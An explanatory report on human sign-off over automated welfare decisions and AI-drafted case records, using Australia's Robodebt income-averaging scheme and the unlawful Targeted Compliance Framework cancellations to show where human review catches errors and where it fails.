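# Human sign-off on automated decisions and AI-drafted records in public services

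## What a human sign-off is and where it comes in a public decision

Human sign-off is a named person's approval of a machine's output before that output takes effect or enters the official record. Public bodies use software to work out benefits and debts, score risk, recommend outcomes and draft case notes, and they often require an official or practitioner, here called the reviewer, to approve the output. Sign-off is used in welfare, immigration, care and social work, and the output can range from a payment amount to three pages of prose about a family.

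Much of the software is simple. Services Australia, the federal agency that pays Australia's social security benefits, has over 600 automated processes, according to its *Automation and Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-27* (2025). It classes about 95% of its automations as rules-based, meaning they apply fixed instructions, such as a payment formula, to the data they receive. Other systems use machine learning, which finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones, or language models, which write text. *Automated Decision-making* (2025), a guide from the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, uses the single term "automated system" for software that makes a decision, recommends one, or only gathers or summarises facts. A single benefit claim can pass through several of these systems.

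### One claim from form to file

Suppose a warehouse worker in Australia loses her job and claims JobSeeker Payment, the country's main unemployment benefit. Part of her online form may already be filled in. Employers report every pay to the Australian Taxation Office through Single Touch Payroll, and Services Australia draws on those reports. According to the agency's staff manual page *Processing JobSeeker Payment (JSP) claims*, the pre-filled items can include the employer's name, the date and reason the job ended, and any leave or redundancy pay. She confirms or rejects the employer and types in her gross pay. She also has to enter how many days a leave payment covers, because the payroll data don't include that number.

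When the claimant submits the form, software opens a work item for staff, loads her provisional details into it and lists the documents the agency has asked her for. An official reviews the claim on screen. The system does some of the calculation automatically. For instance, it applies the higher rate if the claimant is single and has a dependent child.

The calculations continue after the grant. Suppose she picks up casual shifts in a café and has to report her earnings. The software proposes a figure by subtracting the employer's year-to-date total at the previous pay from the total at the latest pay, a method described in Services Australia's *Single Touch Payroll (STP)*. If the totals are $1,650 and $2,400, the proposed pay is $750. The figure goes onto her record only after she has compared it with her payslip, changed it if need be and confirmed it. According to Services Australia's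 *Single Touch Payroll (STP) processing*, the tax office and the agency must first have matched her identity, and the data must be free of gaps and inconsistencies.

An official or a computer program may make the decision. Since 2001, section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act has let the head of the department arrange for programs to make any decision that an officer could make under social security law. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a report from Australia's information regulator, lists 64 federal statutes with provisions for automated decisions. Services Australia processes some claims from beginning to end without staff if business rules identify them as suitable. For others, an official does the tasks that need manual assessment and the outcome is then automated, so nobody signs off the result.

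The agency also states that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision where AI assists. ANU Cybernetics, a group at the Australian National University, reproduces this statement in an online tracker. The two accounts are consistent because the statement covers only AI and most of the agency's automation is rules-based, so an auditor who read only the statement would miss most of the automation.

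The claimant then receives a letter with the result. The Commonwealth Ombudsman considers a printout of the outcome insufficient. A proper statement of reasons sets out the findings of fact and the evidence for them, the legal test, why the agency preferred this result to the alternatives, and how to appeal. The letter can omit a long calculation if the audit trail, the stored record of each step from data to result, contains every element of the calculation and the agency can produce it on request.

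If the letter is a rejection, she can ask for a formal review at any time, without new evidence. But after 13 weeks, Services Australia also requires a new claim, and the rules on dates of effect may change what she receives.

Whatever the result, the claim leaves a file, and the next official starts from it. Some answers on the JobSeeker form pre-populate the Job Seeker Snapshot, a questionnaire for employment services, so a wrong answer on the form can carry over unless the claimant spots it in the Snapshot. Software has also begun to write the prose in such files. *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) describes the spread of AI transcription tools through British public services. These tools record a conversation, turn it into text and often draft a summary or report. An AI-drafted record is a case note, care record, assessment or summary whose first version a language model wrote. The official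 who opens it a year later probably wasn't present for the conversation and may have only the record to rely on.

### Four kinds of output, and what to check in each

Although a calculated amount has a right answer, repeating the subtraction is the least useful part of checking it. The reviewer has to ask whether the inputs belong to this person and this period, and whether the rule is the one in the Act. In the café worker's case, her employer discovers that it under-reported an earlier pay by $200 and corrects the running total. The next subtraction includes that correction and gives $950, although her payslip for that period shows $750. The subtraction is correct, so the reviewer can find the error only by checking the payslip.

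Faults in the rule are harder to see, because every input can be true and every calculation correct. Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme, worked out people's incomes by a method that did not comply with social security law. To find such a fault, the reviewer needs the statute. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to label each business rule with the section of the Act it comes from and to keep old versions of the rules for backdated decisions.

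A risk flag is a score or alert that picks out a case for attention. It contains no finding about the person, so the reviewer has to check the facts that set it off, look for an innocent explanation, and base any adverse conclusion on other evidence. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reported on trials of two models at Services Australia. One helped fraud analysts find high-risk claims, and the other sorted debt work by picking out cases likely to end with no debt. The agency describes both in its documents as "non-decision making". That is right in a narrow sense, but a model that orders the queue affects whose claim an investigator opens first, and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases cannot know what the model passed over.

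Some software recommends an outcome, such as refusing a claim or granting a higher level of care. This is one form of decision support, the general name for software that gives a score, flag or recommendation to the official who decides. To check a recommended outcome, the reviewer has to apply the legal test to the facts independently and then compare the results. This matters most where the law gives the decision-maker discretion, meaning the choice is theirs, as when a statute uses "may" rather than "must". For example, if an Act provides that an official *may* accept a late application, a claimant's three weeks in hospital can justify accepting it even if no programmed rule covers that reason.

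The reviewer may also need to know something about the system. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that where an AI recommendation materially influences a decision, a British authority should inquire into the tool's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case, and should inquire further the more it relies on the tool. He bases this on an older common-law duty to take reasonable steps to get the information a decision needs. The courts leave authorities a lot of room in judging how far to inquire, so his argument is better read as a guide to good practice than as a settled rule. Following it means asking what data the developers trained the system on and how they tested it.

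A reviewer needs to check an AI draft against its source for hallucinations and omissions. Hallucinations are statements that nothing in the source supports, such as a note that a claimant lives with her sister when nobody in the interview mentioned a sister. Omissions take longer to find because nothing in the draft shows that something is missing, so the reviewer has to start from the source and check what the software left out. Parker warns that errors in a summary may be less apparent than errors in a transcript, and asks whether notes will come to hold only what people said, without the silences and body language. A reviewer who was present can add those from memory, but anyone else needs the recording, and even that will not show that the client looked at her husband before each answer.

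### Four places for a person

The strictest arrangement requires a person to review every output before it takes effect. Only this arrangement lets a reviewer stop any kind of wrong letter, payment or note before it does harm, including unusual errors that a filter would miss. It also takes a lot of staff time. Services Australia processed 468.5 million claims in 2023–24 across welfare, child support and health, and spending one minute on each would take about 7.8 million hours. Reviewers may still miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. For example, an official might have the café worker's payslip for $750 open on one screen but approve $950 on the other because the system is usually right. Reviewers also cannot catch a fault that their own materials do not reveal.

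Agencies save labour by letting routine outputs through and sending only exceptions to a person. The reviewer then has time for the odd cases, but everything depends on how the agency has defined odd. The payroll checks show how this works. Services Australia lists six triggers that send a self-service report to compliance officers. One is rejecting an employer twice; another is lowering the pre-filled income by more than $299 in two consecutive fortnights. Most of the six respond to a claimant who departs from the data. There is none for a café worker who shrugs and confirms the inflated $950, and so the error that costs her money reaches nobody. (Her own confirmation is a safeguard of a sort. It is not a sign-off, since she is supplying evidence to the agency and has no authority over its decision.)

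A sample check covers only some decisions. In a 2011–12 audit, the ANAO, Australia's national audit office, described Quality On Line, a system in which a checker reviewed a predetermined sample of each adviser's work before payment. A survey of a stratified sample of claimants ran alongside it and was designed to measure how accurately the agency was paying people across its programs. The current rules for Quality On Line are not public. Services Australia's *Quality On Line (QOL)* contains only a notice that the guideline may be exempt from release and an address for freedom of information requests.

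How useful a sample is depends on how the errors are spread. Suppose that 100 letters in a batch of 10,000 contain scattered mistakes and a checker reads 200. On average the checker will read two of the bad letters, and the other 98 will go out. If instead one faulty rule has spoiled all 10,000, the first letter in the sample is enough to reveal it, provided that the checker compares the letter with the law and not only with the agency's procedure. Automated systems are prone to this second kind of error, so sampling is more valuable for them than one would expect from the small number of letters read. But the agency still has to hold the batch until the checker has finished.

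Last, a person may review a decision only after someone complains. This can correct that case, and an alert agency will then look for others like it, but it doesn't prevent the original mistake. It also depends on the claimant noticing the mistake, understanding the letter and having the energy to object within the time allowed, which is hard for someone who has just lost an income. People rarely complain about mistakes in their favour, so an overpayment can continue until it becomes a debt.

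### Taking, approving and reviewing a decision

An official who takes a decision works from the facts and the law to a result, perhaps with decision support. An official who is asked to sign off, or approve, a decision starts from an existing result and accepts or refuses it. An official who reviews a decision re-examines it after it has taken effect and can leave it standing or replace it. The word "reviewer" can be confusing because it may refer to either the person who signs off an output before it takes effect or the officer who hears an appeal afterwards.

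Approval is the easiest of these to reduce to a formality. A real approver can override the output by replacing it with a different result, such as changing $950 to $750. An official whose screen offers only an "accept" button can't do this. If a person merely passes the output on, the result may legally count as a solely automated decision, one with no meaningful human involvement, even if an official signed it.

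A decision can also carry an official's name without anyone having approved it. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts Australia's federal bills, tells agencies how to write a law that lets a computer make decisions. The law must name a position, usually a minister, departmental secretary or chief executive, whose holder is ultimately responsible. It typically does this by treating the computer's decisions as that person's own, so a secretary can legally have made thousands of decisions without seeing any of them. The guidance also asks agencies to work out what happens when an official substitutes a different decision for the computer's, especially whether the claimant can appeal against the new decision. An agency needs to settle this before its staff start overriding decisions, or the claimant may find the new decision harder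 to challenge than the original.

### Two reasons for asking for a signature

Agencies usually give two reasons for sign-off. The first is to catch errors, because a person may have the payslip, remember the interview or know that the rule does not fit. The second is to keep someone answerable who can explain the decision to the claimant and put it right. Huq notes that legal responsibility stays with the public authority when AI assists an official, but an authority cannot explain a decision unless someone who works there knows what happened.

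A public service can easily have someone answerable for its decisions without anyone catching errors, or the reverse. The nominated secretary is answerable but catches no errors. A team leader who signs 400 letters in a shift is in much the same position. In the opposite case, a pool of skilled checkers corrects amounts all day in a system that does not record who changed what, or why. Fewer wrong payments go out, but nobody can tell a claimant why her payment fell by $80.

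An auditor therefore needs separate evidence for each purpose. The evidence for error-catching is what reviewers did with outputs that were wrong, which signatures alone don't show. The evidence for answerability is a record of who made the decision, under what authority, and how. The Commonwealth Ombudsman expects any automated system to be able to produce this kind of record.

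## Checking a calculated debt: income averaging and Robodebt

Robodebt, Australia's scheme for recovering overpaid benefits, ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services, which later became Services Australia, calculated many of the debts by income averaging. It divided a year's income by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight. But entitlement under the Social Security Act 1991 depends on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Officials used to check these earnings with the employer before raising a debt.

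### How officials checked a discrepancy before 2015

From 2004 the department compared the earnings people had declared to it with the wages employers had reported to the tax office, which produced roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year. Officials ranked these by risk and investigated about 20,000 of the highest, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the Acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on his investigation. The department did not have the resources to look at the rest.

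In those 20,000 cases, the tax figure served only as a reason to investigate. A compliance officer read the file and contacted the recipient to see whether there was a simple explanation. If there wasn't, the officer asked the employer for pay details. Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, part of a Senate committee's report, describes these details as "date-specific". The dates mattered because an annual total doesn't show when in the year the money was earned. Someone can earn $26,000 in a year and still be fully entitled to benefit for half of it.

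Officers sometimes used averaging in those years too. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme found that they did so in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their real earnings (overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023).

### What the scheme removed

The department had been storing its matched data since 2010–11, including hundreds of thousands of discrepancies that nobody had investigated. In early 2015 its officials proposed to review them all. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government expected the wider package to save $1.7 billion over five years. The Royal Commission thought the reasoning was poor because a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and the cases that officers had already investigated had probably yielded most of the money.

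The department could not review so many cases by the old method, so it sent each recipient a letter about the discrepancy and told them to respond online. If the person did not reply, accepted the tax office figure or left some fortnights blank, the software spread that figure evenly over the period of employment reported by the employer, who did not have to be more precise than the financial year. If the average was high enough to reduce the person's benefit for a fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. The department then deducted the money from current benefits or asked for repayment, and it could use debt collectors or take the person's tax refund.

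This meant officers no longer asked employers about pay. The department could still legally demand pay records but stopped doing so in these reviews, so recipients, who had no such power, had to find the records themselves. Some needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Officials had also left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online.

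Officials used to need evidence before they raised a debt, but now they raised one unless the recipient could disprove it. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, which was a warning of the likely result. Many letters concerned benefits that had ended years before, and some went to addresses people had left long before. By 27 January 2017, the department had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

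Answering the letter did not always prevent an incorrect debt. Mr S, a casual security guard who complained to the Ombudsman, said he had claimed benefit only when he had no work. He confirmed the annual income figure online because it was correct. The system then averaged it and produced a debt of $3,777.43, which fell to zero after he asked for a reassessment and updated his employment income.

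The department also added a 10% "recovery fee" to many debts. The Act allows this fee if a person has refused or failed to provide information and has no reasonable excuse. The system applied it automatically to people who had not made contact, some of whom had never received the letter. An official would have needed evidence of the failure to provide information, as well as evidence of the debt, to charge the fee properly.

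### A false debt, step by step

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the financial year on benefit with no earnings. She reports both halves of the year correctly, including the date the job ended. Her employer reports $26,000 to the tax office but gives the whole financial year as the period of employment. The department's record shows no earnings while it was paying her, but the tax record shows $26,000 for the year, so the software flags a discrepancy.

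Averaging $26,000 over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each one, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. Assume that the income test for 2016–17 ignores the first $104 of fortnightly income, takes 50 cents of benefit for each dollar from $104 to $254, and takes 60 cents for each dollar above that. The calculation for each benefit fortnight is then:

- From $104 to $254: $150 × 0.50 = $75.00
- From $254 to $1,000: $746 × 0.60 = $447.60
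- Supposed overpayment: $522.60

Over 13 fortnights this comes to $6,793.80, if she was receiving at least $522.60 a fortnight in benefit. The 10% fee would raise it to $7,473.18, although she actually owes nothing. The example ignores working credits, which let some recipients earn more before their benefit falls. Averaging also understates her income by $1,000 in each fortnight she worked, but she was not on benefit then, so the two errors don't cancel out.

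A reviewer who repeated this calculation would get the same answer and might well approve the debt. The recipient's payslips would reveal the error. Thirteen payslips of $2,000 add up to $26,000, the whole tax figure, so no wages are left to place in the benefit period. Reviewers can check other files the same way, by adding up the dated payslips and comparing the sum with the annual total. A separation certificate, the employer's statement of when a job ended, would also show that the employment period was wrong. The department already had the end date she gave when she claimed, and an officer could have noticed that it conflicted with the employer's dates.

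Her situation was probably common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports an analysis of departmental data prepared for the Royal Commission. Of the people affected by Robodebt, 75% received Newstart Allowance (then the main unemployment benefit) or Youth Allowance. Between 20% and 40% of all people on these payments had earnings while receiving them. If the same was true of those affected by Robodebt, most had no earnings while on benefit, and any wages in their tax records came from other parts of the year.

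Averaging could produce a debt that was too high, but Glenn found that it worked in some people's favour. Some recipients really had been overpaid, because it was easy to make mistakes when reporting irregular shifts against the department's fortnights. Nobody could tell from the average alone which debts were real.

### Staff came back, and averaging continued

Services Australia's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a guide for staff who answer customers' questions, lists four versions of the scheme, beginning with the PAYG Manual Intervention Process in 2015. (PAYG, or pay as you go, is the Australian system of taxing wages.) In July 2015, after a pilot, staff began applying by hand the approach that the department was building into software. They worked through 100,000 discrepancies. Everyone who responded spoke to a compliance officer, who could listen to an explanation and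 enter the data. If a person did not respond, staff still used the tax figure to raise a debt.

The Online Compliance Intervention replaced this process in 2016. The department tried it on about 1,000 cases from July and began sending 20,000 notifications a week in September. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared earlier, and it could count the same earnings twice if it failed to match an employer's name. The department had not tested the response screens with users. By December, newspapers and social media were carrying many stories about wrong debts, and some people first learned of their debts from debt collectors.

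In early 2017 the department began sending letters by registered post, added a phone number and tried to call people who did not complete the review. The next version, Employment Income Confirmation, also began in early 2017, and Check and Update Past Income followed in October 2018. BTW Media notes that these later processes involved more staff. The online system had worked so badly that the department had to bring in many people on short-term contracts or through labour-hire firms to deal with enquiries. The department still averaged income when it had no other information it would accept.

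Most of the reviews came after the public outcry, under later versions that involved more staff. A footnote in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews under the online version before 2017, 681,292 under Employment Income Confirmation and 247,459 under Check and Update Past Income, so the later versions accounted for about 81% of the total.

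### Legal warnings and the end of averaging

Before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. They advised in late 2014 that the law required officials to consider actual fortnightly income. The proposal that reached Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging. It stated, falsely, that the new approach would not change how the department assessed income or calculated payments.

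The Ombudsman's office had a chance to stop the scheme in 2017. Its staff examined the business rules, and Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This was weak reassurance, because the department often lacked the most important information, the person's fortnightly earnings. Glenn also noted that about 20% of people contacted about a discrepancy were found to owe nothing, about the same share as under the manual process. But someone who never saw the letter could not explain the discrepancy, so that person's false debt would be counted among the other 80%.

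Glenn did identify an important omission by the department, which had never modelled how many debts were likely to be too high or too low. He suggested that it test a sizeable sample, including people who had not replied. However, he left the question of legal authority out of his report. Social Services had given his office new internal advice that supported averaging as a last resort. Social Services produced the 2014 advice only when pressed, and falsely explained that Human Services had since changed the proposal. Ministers then cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

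At the first level of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against benefit decisions, members set aside a number of debts because an average could not, by itself, prove what a person had earned or that they owed anything. Human Services followed the tribunal's directions in each case and obtained other evidence, but otherwise ignored the rulings and kept averaging. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish first-level decisions. In mid-2018 Human Services referred one ruling to Social Services, which asked the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm said the law did not permit officials to determine entitlement by averaging tax data. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it.

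Two applications to the Federal Court in 2019 forced a change. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging could not establish the applicant's debt. Human Services decided to recalculate the debt to nil from other evidence, hoping to end the case without a ruling. In September the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said that a debt based on averaged tax data needed further evidence that the person had earned a consistent fortnightly income over periods exactly matching those the employer had declared. The second case, *Amato*, ended in a settlement and a court declaration that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed.

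On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement was final, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely from averages. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Services Australia's Income Compliance Report* describes the change as an end to the use of averaged tax data "without other proof points", so the government could still use an average where there was supporting evidence.

Recipients began a class action the same day. One of their claims was unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had kept money it had no right to. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General told ministers that the government could not defeat this claim. The government then announced refunds and cancelled the unpaid debts. It settled the class action that November, with $112 million in compensation on top of the refunds, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million to settle an appeal.

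The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) covers six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it in a sealed chapter, which the government has since released, as Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reported. It found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers during preparation of the 2015 Cabinet submission, and that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The anti-corruption body did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions made during the investigation were inadmissible in criminal proceedings and the remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

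### Reconciling the numbers of people and dollars

Published figures for the size of Robodebt vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The original plan's figure of 866,857 was the number of possible overpayments from three financial years, not the number of people or confirmed debts. The three later versions involved a total of 1,149,190 reviews, and a person with discrepancies in several years could account for more than one review.

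Sources also differ on the number of people affected. *Robodebt*, a page by the Australian Greens political party, gives 453,000 people and $1.7 billion in debts asserted over the life of the scheme. The Royal Commission reports that about 381,000 people were refunded $746 million, and that the government wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. The Commission's count covers only people who had paid something back. If both counts are right, the other 72,000 or so had debts asserted against them but had paid nothing.

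The $1.751 billion is very close to the total for all debts asserted, which suggests that it includes the debts people had already repaid. Adding the $746 million in refunds to reach a total of $2.5 billion would therefore probably count the refunds twice.

The government lost money on Robodebt. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) puts the net cost to the public budget at $565.195 million, after refunds and other expenses. That figure excludes the hours recipients spent finding old payslips and the distress the demands caused. Ms C, another of the people in Glenn's report, told a minister that she had missed shifts while on the phone to the department, had lost her job and was having suicidal thoughts. Her debt fell from $4,386.09 to $507.55 after a manual reassessment.

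### What the Royal Commission recommended on automation

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made two recommendations specifically about automated decisions. In Recommendation 17.1, it said the government should consider legislation to set a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. It also said that where an agency automates decisions, people should have a clear route to a review. The agency should explain on its website, in plain language, how the process works, and make its business rules and algorithms available so that independent experts can examine them.

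Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making. The body would examine the systems' technical aspects, fairness, bias and ease of use.

Published rules would have let outside lawyers see that the software divided income by the number of fortnights, compare that method with the Act, and challenge it. But the Ombudsman's staff had access to the rules in 2017 and did not challenge the scheme's legal basis. Recommendation 17.2 does not list lawfulness among the things for the audit body to examine. An auditor who checked only that the software worked, treated groups equally and was easy to use could miss the legal fault that ended Robodebt.

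Other recommendations deal with this more directly. Recommendation 15.1 would require every new policy proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law, and 15.2 would attach any legal advice on that point to the versions that go to other agencies and Cabinet ministers. Recommendation 20.4 would have the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant legal conclusions, which would make it harder for an agency to keep losing cases and continue the same practice.

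The government accepted both recommendations on automation in November 2023. A year later, the Australian Government's *Robodebt Royal Commission Implementation update* (2024) still marked them as ongoing. Its wording commits ministers to "consider" legislation and an audit body, although it does promise appropriate oversight and says that the use of automation should accord with legislative protections. By then the government had finished changing the rules for Cabinet proposals. It had accepted 15.1 in full but 15.2 only in principle, preferring summaries of legal issues to copies of the advice. (An auditor comparing the documents will find 57 recommendations in the Commission's list and 56 in the government's response. The government treats the last item, on the secrecy of Cabinet documents, as a closing observation, and rejected it.)

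In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney assesses whether the actual and contemplated reforms could prevent a similar disaster. He argues that they better protect individual rights and show some promise against systemic harm, but do little about the more powerful structural causes. His earlier criticism of averaging had helped prompt the 2018 request to Clayton Utz.

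### Would a human in the loop have prevented it?

The Royal Commission into Robodebt made two recommendations on automation, and neither requires a person to approve each decision. Many people still took the lesson to be that a person should have checked the debts. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun sums up the Commission's key message as "There should have been a human in the loop". This view has considerable merit, since the department had set out to remove staff from the process and the results were terrible. But the history of the scheme shows why requiring a person to approve each decision would not have been enough.

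An official's signature could not have supplied the missing legal authority. A computer program may decide only what an officer could decide, and no officer could lawfully find a debt from an average alone. If an official had signed each of the 99,404 averaged debts that existed by January 2017, the debts would have had the same legal defect. The best evidence that sign-off would not have helped is the manual version of 2015. Staff handled 100,000 discrepancies by hand, but their procedure required them to use the tax figure when nobody replied, so even a careful reviewer who followed it would have approved a false debt.

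Staff could also reach the wrong answer when they had better evidence. Ms H left an employer in November 2010 and told the department so when she claimed benefit. The employer's data listed her as working there for the whole financial year, and the software averaged her income on that basis. She uploaded bank statements and an employment contract, but a compliance officer decided that she had worked there all year, and a debt collector demanded $5,874.53. The department later accepted that the officer had made a mistake and reduced the debt to zero.

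However, checks against dated evidence, such as payslips, did expose false debts. In six of the cases that Glenn describes, reassessment cut the total owed from $20,597.13 to $1,717.34, or by about 92%. An investigator chose these complaints as illustrations, so the percentage can't be generalised to other debts, but they show that officials could find large errors once they had better information. Ms D, for example, asked for an online reassessment of her $2,203.24 debt and, by her account, received a text at two the next morning upholding it. After she handed in her payslips, a specialist recalculated the debt from her actual earnings and reduced it to $332.21.

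Bringing back the old check for everyone would also have removed much of the financial case for the scheme. The scheme's savings depended on not contacting employers and on keeping most recipients away from staff. The department planned about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, roughly 39 times the 20,000 a year that officers had handled before. To check every case properly, it would have had to hire thousands of trained officers or review far fewer people.

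For sign-off to work on calculated debts, a lawyer therefore needs to compare the formula with the Act before the agency issues the first debt. The agency can then give reviewers a rule taken from the Solicitor-General's advice, that they must refuse any debt based on averaged income unless separate evidence shows that the person earned a steady amount over the same dates. Reviewers also need a way to get that evidence, if necessary by using the agency's powers to obtain it from the employer. If they cannot find it, they must be able to close the case without a debt, even when the recipient has not replied.

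## Deciding which decisions a person must take

An agency with a lawful rule still has to choose which decisions to give to people, because it cannot afford a careful human check of every output. Five questions, asked in this order, sort most cases:

1. Does the law confer a discretion? If the Act says "may", or asks for a judgement such as whether a support is reasonable, an official should decide. Software can still collect the facts and do the arithmetic.
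2. Is the outcome adverse? A refusal, cut, cancellation or debt needs more protection than a grant.
3. Can the agency undo the decision before harm occurs? Back pay in June does not reverse an eviction in May.
4. Do reliable data settle the facts that the law asks about?
5. Has the person been heard? They need to know what the agency believes about them and have a real chance to answer before it acts.

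If there is no discretion and the outcome is favourable, software can decide as long as the data are reliable. If the outcome is adverse, software should decide only when the answers to questions 3, 4 and 5 are all yes.

Australian courts have not yet made clear whether an official must exercise every discretion personally, and a parliament can authorise a computer to exercise one. The default should therefore be cautious. *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation into cancelled benefits, repeats the office's advice that agencies should not automate a discretion before getting independent external legal advice.

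An agency should ask these questions about each step of a case. Stopping someone's benefit, for example, can involve deciding whether they missed an appointment, whether they had an excuse, and whether stopping the money is a sensible response.

### Granting a rule-based payment

The warehouse worker's claim for JobSeeker Payment after losing her job is a good candidate for automation. If she meets the conditions, the Act entitles her to the payment, and her age, relationship status and children determine the rate. She wants the money quickly. Payroll data and her own answers supply most of the facts, and she has been heard in the sense that she filled in the form.

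Software that can grant a claim should not refuse one on its own. It may fail to match the claimant's identity or find that a document is missing, but neither proves that the claimant is ineligible. The software can therefore grant claims that pass every test, but it should send all others to an official. An official should also decide whether to grant a claim at a lower rate than requested, because that is a partial refusal.

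Even a simple payment can require an official to judge whether someone's situation qualifies. In the Ombudsman's 2025 figures, JobSeeker paid between $715.10 and $836.50 a fortnight for the groups he describes, but a single parent in limited exceptional circumstances, such as a foster carer, could get $1,011.50. The agency should also check a sample of automatic grants for overpayments.

### Cancelling a benefit: when "must" became "may"

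Since 2018, Australia has used the Targeted Compliance Framework to penalise people on benefits who miss compulsory tasks such as job searches and appointments. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy. Contracted companies called providers set most people's tasks and record a demerit when someone misses one without a valid reason. After five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether the person is capable of meeting the requirements. If it decides the person is capable, they enter the Penalty Zone, where they lose one week's payment for a first failure and two weeks' payment for a second. After a third, their payment is cancelled and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

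An official at Services Australia looked into each Penalty Zone failure and decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse. If the official was not satisfied, they recorded the failure, and the software cancelled the payment as soon as a third was recorded. This matched the law at first, because section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said the decision-maker "must" impose the penalty.

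On 8 April 2022, an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officials now had to decide whether cancellation was the right response even when there was no reasonable excuse. In its explanation of the bill, the government gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

The agencies did not change the software or the procedure. Officials went on recording failures and the software went on cancelling payments, so a person took part in every case but nobody took the decision that the Act now required. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the second report on the affair, counts 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between 8 April 2022 and 4 July 2024. (The figure of 964 often quoted is the number of people.)

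The mistake began while the department was preparing the bill. Its policy staff thought the amendment would give better legal support to existing practice, and assumed the department's lawyers knew how much of the process was automated. The lawyers assumed the policy staff understood the new wording. They later said the amendments were "never designed to support automation of decisions".

Services Australia came close to finding the problem in April 2021, when it asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and called it "critically important" to meet. The two agencies met four days later. The department then repeated that the bill was not meant to change any process, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman found no sign that Services Australia pursued the issue further.

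Later checks also missed the fault. The department tested whether the software followed its business rules, which still contained the old law. Services Australia had a quality check for decisions that legislation did not support, but the agency assumed the automatic cancellations were lawful. To catch this kind of fault, someone has to start from the amended section, list each decision it requires, and find the point in the process where an official takes it. Here, they would have found that officials had a screen for the excuse but no screen for deciding whether to cancel.

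The answers to the other four questions were also reasons for a person to decide. Cancellation cost a recipient at least $1,430.20 over four weeks at the $715.10 fortnightly rate. People losing the payment already lived below the poverty line, which the Ombudsman put at $978 a fortnight for a single adult, and an appeal might succeed only after the rent was due.

The file did not settle the facts either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's staff observed Services Australia interviews and found that providers' background notes were often minimal and generic. Between July and September 2024, 61% of findings that someone was not capable of meeting their requirements rested on newly disclosed information. In the examples the Ombudsman reviewed, the outcome depended most on how well people could speak up for themselves and whether they would share personal details with an official they had never dealt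 with. The official hearing the person therefore has to ask good questions, because some people will not volunteer the fact that would let them keep their payment.

### The pause, the compensation and the return of cancellations

Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising the department on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice on it, received a draft in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was unsure whether the department should have stopped them in September, but thought the March draft gave it enough reason to act without delay. In his view, the department chose to pass the risk to job seekers. The department first briefed his office in late November 2024, and the secretary announced the pause in February 2025. That month, Services Australia was still sending letters warning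 that another failure could lead to cancellation.

The Ombudsman counts a further 45 people whose payments the system wrongly cancelled after the secretary decided to pause cancellations. These cancellations came under a different section, 42AM, which applies when someone fails to reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to. The department paused that section on 24 September 2024. An agency that stops making a type of decision needs to find every section of the law and every piece of software that produces the same result, and then check that the results have stopped.

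First Nations people made up 46% of those affected by the unlawful section 42AF(2) cancellations, but averaged 16% of people using the employment service. About a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or significant caring responsibilities. The department decided to compensate only people who would have kept their payment if an official had applied the discretion lawfully. By 1 December 2025 it had recommended $936,124.80 for 651 of the 964 people affected, so by its assessment about two-thirds of them would have kept their payment if an official had made a lawful decision.

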